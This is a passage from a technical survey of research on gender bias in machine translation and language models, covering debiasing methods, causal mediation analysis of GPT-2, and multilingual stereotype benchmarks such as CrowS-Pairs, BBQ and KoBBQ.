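An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token before the first layer. Debiasing embeddings does change the inside of a model, but researchers developed the technique for word vectors on their own, without studying what a translation system does with them. The best-known method, hard debiasing, dates from 2016. It finds a direction *g* that separates words such as "he" and "she", and removes that direction from every word *w* that should be neutral:

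*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, trained English-to-Spanish systems with debiased word embeddings. These systems had slightly higher BLEU scores (about 30.0 to 30.2) than a baseline without pretrained embeddings (29.8). The researchers also tested whether "friend" was translated as the feminine *amiga* in sentences like "I've known Mary for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". The baseline got this right 69.5% of the time, and a system with debiased embeddings in both encoder and decoder got it right every time.

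Most of that improvement didn't come from debiasing, because ordinary pretrained embeddings in the same two places reached 90%. With debiased embeddings in the decoder alone, the score was 0%. Results that vary this much on one sentence template are weak evidence that debiasing works.

Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, ran a harder test with the anti-stereotypical half of WinoMT. They debiased an existing translation system, OPUS-MT, with hard debiasing and two newer methods. In the best configurations, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. Hard debiasing and one of the newer methods, LEACE, slightly lowered BLEU scores. Debiasing the whole vocabulary garbled the translations, and debiasing only the professions that were single tokens worked best. This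 may explain the weak Russian result, since 59% of professions were single tokens for the Russian system, compared with 83% for the German one.

These gains are modest, and Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing hides gender information instead of removing it. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort their vectors into two groups without any gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

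The formula shows why so much information survives. After debiasing, the similarity between two words *u* and *w* is

*u*′ · *w*′ = *u* · *w* − (*u* · *g*)(*w* · *g*)

If only a small part of each vector lies along *g*, the last term is tiny and the similarity hardly changes. "Nurse" has moved away from "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

The main reply is that users see translations, not vectors. Iluz and colleagues argue for measuring bias in a system's output because it doesn't necessarily correlate with bias in the embeddings. Their results support this. Hard debiasing improved German translations even though it leaves gender recoverable. LEACE provably stops any linear classifier from recovering gender from the vectors it changes, but it did not produce an unbiased translator.

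The reply is convincing for a finished translation system if the tests cover the sentences people actually translate, but less so when someone trains another system on the debiased vectors. Gonen and Goldberg gave the example of a CV-screening program, which could learn to favour men from the associations that remain.

### Balancing the training data

Training data usually mentions more men than women. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) used English-German data in which 4.8% of sentences referred only to men and 0.7% only to women. An obvious remedy is to add counterfactual data, which pairs each sentence about a man with a copy about a woman, and vice versa.

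Swapping a short list of gendered words mostly works in English, but in translation someone also has to change the gender of every affected word in the target language. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, avoided this work by swapping the English words and having their existing system translate the new sentences. Further training on the original and swapped sentences raised WinoMT accuracy by about 4 points in German and 3 in Spanish but lowered it by 3 in Hebrew, with almost no change in BLEU. The weakness of this method is that half of the supposedly balanced data consists of translations from a biased system.

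To deal with this, Choubey and colleagues collected real English sentences that referred to only one gender, translated them with the existing system, and discarded translations containing words of the wrong gender. One rejected German translation had changed a passenger using "her phone" to a man using his phone. Only 150,000 of the 4.2 million feminine sentences for French passed the filter. After they added equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences to the training data, WinoMT accuracy rose by up to 11.2 points. BLEU changed by less than one point in all five languages, mostly upwards.

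### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne got much larger gains from much less data. For each of 194 professions, they wrote two sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", one with "his" and one with "her", and prepared translations. They then fine-tuned the already trained system, continuing its training on these 388 sentences, which took minutes on one graphics processor.

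Fine-tuning on 388 near-identical sentences makes the system forget some of what it learned earlier, because it adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the system has learned, and nothing in those sentences trains it to keep translating news well. In German, training until the system had fully learned the new set raised WinoMT accuracy by 25 points but lowered BLEU by 6 points.

Stopping early helps. Another remedy is to mix ordinary sentences into the new data, as *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a survey, describes. Saunders and Byrne also tried a penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which changes the quantity that training minimises:

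*L*′ = *L* + λ Σⱼ *F*ⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Here *L* is the ordinary training loss, θⱼ is the current value of weight *j*, and θⱼᴮ is its value before fine-tuning. *F*ⱼ estimates how much the original translation ability depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the weights that are important for general translation close to their original values and lets the others change freely.

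Their most effective remedy does not change the original system. That system translates the sentence, and a program then lists versions of the translation with different genders, such as *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin*. The fine-tuned system only chooses among these versions, so its forgetting during fine-tuning can do little harm to the rest of the sentence. Each table cell gives WinoMT accuracy followed by BLEU.

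| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 60.1 / 42.7 | 49.6 / 27.8 | 51.3 / 23.8 |
| Counterfactual data | 64.0 / 42.5 | 52.8 / 27.7 | 48.3 / 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3 / 40.8 | 68.6 / 26.7 | 65.7 / 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, fully trained | 85.3 / 36.5 | 72.4 / 25.3 | 72.6 / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences with weight penalty | 74.2 / 42.2 | 67.8 / 27.2 | 65.2 / 23.3 |
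| Choosing among gender versions | 81.7 / 42.5 | 68.4 / 27.7 | 63.8 / 23.6 |

Choosing among versions keeps most of the gain and lowers BLEU by at most 0.2 points. It also works on other companies' systems, because it needs only their output. Saunders and Byrne used it to raise the accuracy of Google Translate's 2019 German translations from 59.4% to 80.0%.

Part of the gain could come from learning vocabulary, since the 388 sentences include professions that appear in WinoMT. When the researchers replaced those sentences, German accuracy was 71.2% instead of 78.3%, so more than half of the improvement remained. A harder problem is that WinoMT scores only one of the two people in each sentence. A system that made both people feminine whenever the sentence contained "she" would get a perfect score. Training on sentences with a single person could teach a system to do this, and the accuracy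 figures can't rule it out.

*Translate With Care* (2025) describes 3,950 test cases for translation out of genderless languages. After fine-tuning on them, the translation model mBART-50 outperformed newer and larger models, including commercial ones. The comparison favours mBART-50, since the other models had not trained on these cases.

### Prompts

An easier approach is to ask a chatbot-style model for less biased translations. Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The power of Prompts* with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They included five example translations in every prompt and varied the examples and the instructions.

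| Prompt | Spanish accuracy | Catalan accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General examples | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Examples with gendered words, from talks | 49.9% | 46.9% |
| The same, plus an explanation of gender bias | 50.6% | 46.9% |
| Invented examples in the style of WinoMT | 49.8% | 46.6% |
| The same, with detailed reasoning steps | 60.6% | 55.2% |
| The same, with short reasoning steps | 65.0% | 58.8% |

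Neither mentioning gender bias in the prompt nor including examples of women in unexpected jobs improved Llama 2's translation accuracy much. Accuracy rose only when the examples also stated which person the pronoun referred to before giving the translation. This suggests that the model's main problem was failing to use the pronoun. The best prompt made Llama 2 about as accurate as dedicated translation systems, although Google Translate was still ahead in Spanish, at 70.9%.

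The best prompt lowered BLEU by 0.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the language and test set. It reduced ΔS in Spanish, but only from 32.0 to 22.1. The researchers chose the prompt by its WinoMT score and wrote its examples to resemble WinoMT, so the 12-point gain probably overstates its effect on other text, though it also helped on two other gender tests. Later work selects examples by attribution instead of writing them by hand.

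### When the source is ambiguous

All these gains are on sentences with one correct gender. "The doctor had been busy" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so a system can offer both a masculine and a feminine translation. WinoMT accuracy can't measure this, because it counts only one form as correct. Stafanovičs and colleagues note that offering an alternative works only for simple sentences. Two people of unknown gender give four possible translations, and three give eight.

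The standard scores can mislead here. Choubey and colleagues imagine two systems that are equally good on "he" and "she" sentences. One translates every "they" as masculine, and the other splits them evenly between masculine and feminine. The always-masculine system has lower masculine precision, so its ΔG is negative and it appears to favour women. Choubey and colleagues propose ΔR, the difference in recall between men and women, which leaves out the neutral sentences. This removes the distortion, but both systems score 0, so ΔR doesn't detect the masculine default either.

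Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, measured how undecided a system is. They drew 128 random translations of each sentence from the model and calculated the entropy, a measure of how much the samples vary. In the simplest version, which looks only at the gender of one noun, a share *p* of feminine forms gives

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

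This measure is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they split evenly. A fair system should score near 0 for "she" and near 1 for "they".

One of their test sentences is "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". They also tested it with "they" in place of "she". The table shows how many of the 128 samples had a feminine mechanic before and after hard debiasing of OPUS-MT.

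| Pronoun | Spanish, original | Spanish, debiased | Ukrainian, original | Ukrainian, debiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| she | 43 | 55 | 72 | 128 |
| they | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |

If the remaining samples were masculine, the original Spanish system had an entropy of 0.92 for "she" and 0 for "they", almost the reverse of what it should be. Debiasing produced a few more correct translations of "she" but left "they" entirely masculine. In Ukrainian, it made every translation of "she" correct but changed "they" from always masculine to always feminine, and an accuracy score would show only the improvement for "she".

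For their main results, the researchers used a version of entropy based on how similar whole translations are to each other, which also picks up gender on verbs and adjectives. They then compared unambiguous with ambiguous sentences:

Δ*H* = (*H*unambiguous − *H*ambiguous) / average of the two

A fair system should have a negative score, which means more variation when the gender is unspecified. Debiasing lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.11 for French and from 0.09 to 0.08 for Spanish, but both stayed positive. The Ukrainian score stayed at about −0.1, and the Russian score got worse, rising from −0.08 to 0.08.

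This is evidence against one fairly weak method, which changed accuracy on the unambiguous sentences by less than one point in every language. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did not test fine-tuned or prompted systems, but *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* found a similar split in newer models. Translation-specific tuning made those models better at following pronouns, but their masculine default persisted.

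## First studies of where models carry gender, 2020 to 2022

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first attempts to find the parts of a model that produce gender bias. It examined English text generation rather than translation, and borrowed a method that medical researchers use to work out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step.

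### Causal mediation analysis

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, the next word to the disease, and one attention head or neuron to the aspirin. Models are easier to study than patients because a researcher can see the next word for the same sentence both with and without the change.

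Take the prompt "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by the probability of the stereotypical one:

*y* = *p*(he) / *p*(she)

A value below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype, and 1 means that it has no preference. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man" (or "doctor" with "woman"). If *z* is the output of the head or neuron under study, the three effects for this prompt are:

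Total effect = *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1

Direct effect = *y*(man, with *z* from the "nurse" run) / *y*(nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = *y*(nurse, with *z* from the "man" run) / *y*(nurse) − 1

The researchers then averaged each effect over many prompts. The table works through one prompt with invented probabilities.

| Prompt and intervention | *p*(he) | *p*(she) | *y* | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
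| "The nurse said that" | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | |
| "The man said that" | 30% | 3% | 10 | Total: 49 |
| "The man said that", *z* from "nurse" | 27% | 3% | 9 | Direct: 44 |
| "The nurse said that", *z* from "man" | 10% | 10% | 1 | Indirect: 4 |

Copying only this part from the "man" run into the "nurse" run removes the preference for "she", but the part accounts for only 4 of the total effect of 49. The direct and indirect effects add up to 48 here, close to the total. They need not do so in a transformer, but Vig and colleagues found that this roughly held for attention heads. In their own example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "nurse", and "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4% after "man", a total effect of about 93.

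The total effect reflects more than bias. Suppose a model gives "he" and "she" 10% each after "nurse", so *y* is 1 and there is no stereotype. If *y* were 10 after "man", the total effect would still be 9, even though "man" ought to make "he" more likely. A part of the model with a large indirect effect on these prompts may therefore carry the ordinary meaning of "man" and have little to do with assumptions about nurses.

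### Which heads and neurons carried the effect

Vig and colleagues mainly studied five sizes of GPT-2, an English model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 occupations. They used "neuron" to mean one number in a word's vector after a given layer, rather than a unit inside a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and 57% of that group were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

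This concentration in the early layers is partly a result of the experiment's design. The two prompts differ by one word, and the researchers changed neurons only at that word. Replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as typing "man", so changing the embeddings was bound to affect the output.

The attention experiments are better evidence about stereotypes. The researchers took WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probability of "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer, with that of "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse. They then replaced "she" with "he". Neither occupation states a gender, so the swap should not change the relative probabilities of the two endings in a model without stereotypes.

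GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Changing the attention weights of 10 of these 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 linked the pronoun to the stereotypical person, and another in layer 4 linked it to the other person. The heads worked largely independently, because their separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons were changed together.

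| Model | Parameters | Total effect, WinoBias | Total effect, occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 million | 0.12 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 1.05 | 225.2 |

Larger models generally stereotyped more on WinoBias. The researchers measured this after removing sentences on which swapping the pronoun had a negative or very small effect. For GPT-2 small, this filter left 87 of 160 sentences and roughly doubled the total effect, from 0.12 to 0.25. Without the filter, the trend with model size was similar and the most important heads were largely the same.

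The paper also reports a much larger total effect for occupations associated with women (129 in GPT-2 small) than for those associated with men (15). These labels are probably swapped. The list has nearly five times as many occupations associated with men, so the overall average could be 112 only if the larger figure were for those occupations.

The results only partly held in other models. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 write text from left to right, a few attention heads also accounted for most of the gender effect. In BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, whether this pattern appeared depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. No other family of models had quite the same pattern of neurons as GPT-2.

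In their one test beyond "he" and "she", Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effect was small and spread evenly over the layers, which they took as a sign that GPT-2 had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test is hard to interpret because "they" can also refer to several people, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

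### Before and after debiasing

If a few parts carry most of the bias, a successful debiasing method should change those parts. Jeoung and Diesner (2022) checked this in GPT-2 small in *What Changed?*. They debiased the model in two ways. One was training on text with gendered words swapped. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the model depends less on any one association. They also trained versions of the model to detect toxic comments.

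Word swapping lowered the total effect on occupation prompts from 2.87 to 2.05, and dropout lowered it to 1.86. The largest changes were in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as a layer. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that harmful associations may originate there, but the experiment again changed a single word, which makes effects in the early layers more likely to appear.

The most important attention heads were in layer 0 in the original GPT-2, layers 1 and 5 after word swapping, and layer 10 after toxicity training. This is weak evidence that debiasing moves the bias to other heads, because the top heads vary between experiments even without debiasing. Vig and colleagues had found them in layers 4 and 5 of the same original model. The comparison also covers only the top three heads of each model, on one pair of sentences.

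Toxicity training reduced the total effect to 0.12, much further than either debiasing method did. Jeoung and Diesner interpret this as a reduction in bias, but retraining the model to label comments could instead have made it worse at predicting pronouns. Vig and colleagues also measured 0.12 in an untrained GPT-2, which has not learned the difference between "man" and "nurse". The two studies used different prompts, so the match may be a coincidence.

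Other bias tests gave conflicting results on whether the debiasing had worked, so a map of what changed inside the model is of limited use. In one test, GPT-2 scored the more stereotypical of two sentences higher 56.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Word swapping lowered this to 55.0%, while dropout raised it to 57.6%. In a test of how closely the model associates names with topics such as science and the arts, word swapping raised one of the scores from almost zero to 0.93, a strong association.

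### Shared and separate encoders

In multilingual translation systems, bias may also come from how much of the model the languages share. In *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues compared three designs on the same European Parliament data in English, German, Spanish and French. The shared system had one encoder and one decoder for all four languages. The language-specific system had a separate encoder and decoder for each language, all trained jointly. Each bilingual system translated one language pair in one direction.

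| Translation from English | System | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy | ΔG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | Bilingual | 21.6 | 64.1% | 5.7 |
| German | Shared | 21.4 | 53.9% | 23.6 |
| German | Language-specific | 22.0 | 56.3% | 17.5 |
| Spanish | Bilingual | 25.8 | 46.0% | 22.9 |
| Spanish | Shared | 28.1 | 51.7% | 24.8 |
| Spanish | Language-specific | 29.5 | 54.2% | 20.7 |
| French | Bilingual | 26.7 | 42.2% | 21.6 |
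| French | Shared | 28.4 | 45.6% | 25.0 |
| French | Language-specific | 29.7 | 45.8% | 28.5 |

The language-specific system was about 2.5 points more accurate than the shared one in German and Spanish. In French the two were nearly equal, and both were about as accurate as a system that always used the masculine. The shared system also had the better ΔG in French, so the evidence for separate encoders is a fairly small difference in two languages.

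An earlier version of the study, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), has stronger evidence. When the researchers added a million English-Russian sentence pairs to the training data, the shared system's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 51.7% in German and from 51.7% to 44.8% in Spanish. The language-specific system's accuracy rose to 65.5% and 57.9%, which put it more than 13 points ahead in both languages. In Russian, the shared system was slightly better (35.4% against 32.1%), though both scored low.

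To find out why, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the encoder's vectors for the occupation and for the word "The" in front of it. "The" has no gender of its own, so any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence. The classifier did better on the language-specific system for both words. It did best on the English-German bilingual system, which also had the highest translation accuracy.

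They also used attention to measure how much each English word contributed to the system's choice of gendered article in the translation. This measure multiplies each attention weight by the size of the vector it applies to, which makes it more informative than the weight alone. The shared system relied more on "The" and the occupation, whose vectors contained little gender information. The language-specific system relied more on the rest of the sentence, including the pronoun.

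Their explanation is that one set of weights has to serve every language, so training favours features the languages share and discards language-specific ones such as gender. Another possibility is that the shared encoder gets less practice at using a distant pronoun because it also learns from German, Spanish and French sentences, where the noun or article usually shows the gender. The study didn't test either explanation by intervening in the model. The classifier results also don't fully account for the differences in translation. Adding Russian changed the classifier's accuracy by at most about 3%, while the language-specific system's German translations improved by 9 points.

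Sharing representations across languages doesn't always increase bias. In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) studied translation between French and Italian by systems trained without paired text in those two languages. Making the encoder's vectors less specific to each language reduced the masculine bias. The source sentences in their tests always marked gender grammatically. Language-neutral vectors may therefore do little harm when many words in the source sentence mark gender, but more when only a single English pronoun does.

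### How gender passes from French to English

*Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examines how gender information in a French sentence reaches the pronoun in its English translation. In *L'actrice a terminé son travail* ("The actress has finished her work"), *son* can mean "his" or "her" because it agrees with *travail* (work), so a translation system has to get the gender from the subject. The team wrote 3,394 sentences of this form, half about women and half about men. Their system, a transformer with 77 million parameters, produced the right pronoun in 78.5% of the masculine sentences and 26.3% of the feminine ones.

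They considered three routes. The decoder could attend directly to the French noun when it generates the pronoun. It could rely on its own vector for the English noun, which might have picked up the gender earlier. Or it could attend to *son*, if the encoder had already added the subject's gender to that word's vector.

Probes detected the subject's gender everywhere they were applied. Their accuracy was 90.0% on the encoder's final vector for *son* and 86.4% on the one for the full stop, compared with about 49% when labels were randomly assigned. The decoder's vector for "The" also encoded the subject's gender, although the word is the same for men and women.

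The researchers then tested whether the system used the information in *son*. They replaced the word's vector with one from a sentence about a female pharmacist, left the other words alone, and let the system finish the translation. The share of translations with "her" rose only from 13.4% to 17.3%. A vector from a sentence about a postman made almost no difference. The probe's 90% accuracy was therefore very weak evidence of what the system relied on. The vector for *son* may still matter, because every other word still carried the original gender and could have made up for the change. Wisniewski and colleagues did not run the same test on the other two routes. They concluded that the choice of pronoun draws on information spread over many words. *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*, which covers translation in both directions, also concludes that there are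 several routes.

In speech translation, where a speaker's voice can indicate gender, models also sometimes contained gender information without using it. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports that some translations had the wrong gender even though a probe could identify the right one from the model's vectors.

### Why "his" keeps winning

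*Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found a likely reason. It compared the translation system's predictions with those of a language model trained on only the English half of the data. After "The baker has finished", the language model predicts the next word from the English alone, while the translation system can also use the French sentence, so the difference between their predictions shows what the French contributes.

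| French subject | "his", English only | "her", English only | "his", with French | "her", with French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminine article and noun | 15.8% | 2.2% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
| Feminine article, noun with one form | 9.8% | 2.2% | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| Masculine article and noun | 15.8% | 2.2% | 58.9% | 3.7% |

A feminine article and noun in the French made "her" about ten times as likely, so the gender information clearly reached the decoder. But "his" started out seven times as likely as "her", and it also became more likely because *son* is translated with a possessive. On average, "his" remained more likely than "her". In this system, at least, much of the masculine default came from the decoder's learned preferences in English, where "his" was about twice as common as "her" in the training data.

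The bias was worse for rare words. "Her" was more likely than "his" (31.5% to 23.2%) when a feminine French noun was common enough to be a single token, but "his" was more likely (28.9% to 17.6%) when the noun was split into four or more pieces, even though some of those pieces were feminine endings such as *-ière*.

Training may also reinforce this tendency. A model learns from its errors, and it can often predict "his" correctly without using the French. Masculine sentences therefore do little to train the encoder to pass on gender information. Feminine sentences do more, but there are fewer of them. The researchers measured the corrections that further training would make to the finished system. In the encoder, corrections from masculine sentences were 65% to 77% as large as those from feminine ones, depending on the layer.

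To test this explanation, they trained the system again with a higher cost for pronoun errors. If *s*(*w*) is the system's score for word *w* and *g* is the correct word, the new training loss is

*L* = −*s*(*g*) + log Σ exp( *s*(*w*) + *c*(*w*, *g*) )

where the sum runs over all words *w* in the vocabulary. The extra cost *c* is positive when the system confuses "his" and "her" or uses "its" for either, and zero for everything else. It raises the score of the wrong pronoun during training, so the system has to learn to prefer the right one by a wider margin.

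Accuracy on feminine sentences rose by 2.2 to 3.2 points, to about 35%, and accuracy on masculine sentences hardly changed. The rise supports the explanation, but accuracy was still more than 40 points lower on feminine sentences than on masculine ones. mBART, which is eight times as large and was trained on far more data, reached 61% to 65% on the feminine sentences without any special treatment.

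### Acting on the results

The new loss function changed how the whole system learned, without targeting any particular part. Vig and colleagues suggested that mediation analysis could show where to intervene, but they didn't try it. No one tested whether their findings held in much larger models until researchers applied causal tracing, a related method, to LLaMA models.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, did use mediation analysis to choose which attention heads to change. They picked the ten most important heads in GPT-2 small and fine-tuned only those on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They also picked ten heads with their own method, DiffMask+, which searches for a good group of heads instead of ranking them one at a time. The table shows the percentage improvement over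 the original model on two bias tests and on predicting ordinary text. Negative numbers mean the model got worse.

| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs (bias) | WinoBias (bias) | Ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | −44.2 |
| Attention in the last four layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | −12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | −17.0 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5 | 1.4 | −16.6 |
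| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | −17.5 |

On CrowS-Pairs, which covers more than occupations, fine-tuning the chosen heads worked clearly better than fine-tuning random ones. On WinoBias, ten random heads did slightly better than the chosen ones. Fine-tuning a few heads harmed ordinary text prediction less than fine-tuning the whole model, whether the heads were chosen or random.

Chintam and colleagues found the heads mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle layers of the same model. The results probably differ because Chintam and colleagues searched with prompts like "The nurse said that" instead of WinoBias sentences. This may also explain why changing the heads they found improved the WinoBias score so little.

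## Testing for stereotypes in many languages, from 2022

WinoMT and its variants test a model's translations for stereotypes about gender and occupations. Language models also write text and answer questions, and they can stereotype people by religion, age, nationality and much else. Paired sentences and ambiguous questions are two widely used formats for testing for these stereotypes in English. Since 2022, researchers have adapted both to many other languages.

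### Paired sentences

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid people in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe. In one pair, the first sentence calls a discovery "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second replaces "female" with "male". About a third of the 1,508 pairs concern race, and the rest cover eight other kinds of bias.

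The test was designed for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. To score a sentence *S*, a program hides one word at a time and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

score(*S*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | all the other words in *S*)

Here the *u*ᵢ are the words that both sentences share. The words that differ always stay visible. Otherwise, a model might score a sentence about John higher than one about Shaniqua only because "John" is a more common name.

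The result is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher score, so 50% means no overall preference. The result was 60.5% for BERT, and 64.1% and 67.0% for two newer models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Some of the pairs are badly made. One changes "People from the Middle East" to "People from the Canada", which makes the second sentence less likely simply because it is ungrammatical. Another contrasts mentally ill people with White people, although a person can be both.

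The scoring method also doesn't suit most current models, which write from left to right and can't use later words to fill a gap. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a multilingual model of this type, reports results on English and French pairs but cautions that the test's original validation doesn't apply. Scores for the two types of model are therefore hard to compare.

### Ambiguous questions

The second format is based on a model's answers instead of its word probabilities. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses short stories about two people from different groups. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The model must answer "Who is bad at math?" by choosing the girl, the boy or an option such as "not known". The correct answer is "not known", because the story doesn't say.

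A longer version of the story gives the answer by saying that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, or the other way round. Each story also comes with the opposite question, "Who is good at math?", to separate a stereotype about maths from a habit of always answering "the girl". A program generated the full test's 58,492 questions from 325 templates.

The bias score for the ambiguous questions is

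bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × biased answers / non-"unknown" answers − 1)

An answer is biased if it fits the stereotype. Here, the biased answers are "the girl" to the question of who is bad at maths and "the boy" to the question of who is good at it. The score runs from −1 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every answer fits it).

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It says "unknown" 60 times, gives 30 biased answers and gives 10 that go against the stereotype. Its accuracy is 0.6, so its score is

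(1 − 0.6) × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Subtracting the 10 answers against the stereotype from the 30 biased ones and dividing by 100 gives the same number. A score of 0.2 therefore means that the share of biased answers is 20 percentage points higher than the share of answers against the stereotype, not that 20% of answers are biased.

A score of 0 doesn't distinguish a model that always answers "unknown" from one that never does and instead picks one of the two people at random.

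When the story contains the answer, the score leaves out the first factor, (1 − accuracy). The correct answer fits the stereotype in half of these questions, so a model that gets them all right scores 0.

In 2021, every model that Parrish and colleagues tested leaned towards the stereotype when it wrongly chose a person in an ambiguous story. These errors matched the stereotype 56% of the time for the smallest model and about 77% for UnifiedQA, the most capable. Even when the story gave the answer, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer fitted the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues warn that a bias score near zero doesn't prove a model is unbiased, and that the test covers only stereotypes from the English-speaking United States.

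### Why translating a test is not enough

A translated test still measures the stereotypes of the country where it was written. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) cites OECD figures for 2021 showing that women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but only 36% in the United States. WinoMT's US-based labels classify a female doctor as anti-stereotypical even when the translation is into Latvian. If Latvian speakers tend to picture a doctor as a woman, a system that follows their stereotype will appear to resist one. Employment figures alone can't show how Latvian speakers picture doctors, so a test designer has to ask them.

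Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this for South Korea in *KoBBQ*. They had 100 people answer each survey question about which groups Koreans associate with a given trait, and dropped any stereotype that more than half said didn't exist. Some stereotypes applied to different groups in Korea. BBQ links drug use to poverty, for example, while the Korean stereotype links it to wealth. Of the 268 templates in the final test, 107 kept the original stereotype and group, 42 changed the group, and 119 were new, covering subjects such as education and home region. The researchers also dropped many of their own ideas because of the survey, including 17 of their 28 templates on political orientation.

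Names and customs are easier to replace. The Korean test mentions the E-Mart chain instead of Walmart. In *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa and Lee (2024) changed the surname Smith to Cruz and Thanksgiving to Christmas.

Terms for social groups don't always have equivalents in other languages. English terms such as "bisexual" define people by whom they are attracted to, whereas Filipino terms depend more on how people express themselves and their role in society. *Bakla* covers people whom English speakers might call gay men, nonbinary people or trans women. Gamboa and Lee therefore used *bakla* and three other local terms. They also left out stereotypes about bisexual, asexual and pansexual people because they judged that these stereotypes had not become established in the Philippines.

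For *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), Névéol, Dupont and colleagues removed some American stereotypes, including one that links gay people to the colour pink, and added sentences from French contributors. The three French models and one multilingual model they tested favoured the stereotypical sentence in most categories. *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary* extends the collection to more languages, and *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) compares Dutch models with English and French ones.

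Some languages mark too little gender for a directly translated test to work. As with WinoMT in Basque, English sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical in Filipino, which uses *siya* for both. Gamboa and Lee therefore replaced the first pronoun with *ang babae* (the woman) or *ang lalaki* (the man). Researchers working on Finnish, which has the same problem, used names such as John and Mary.

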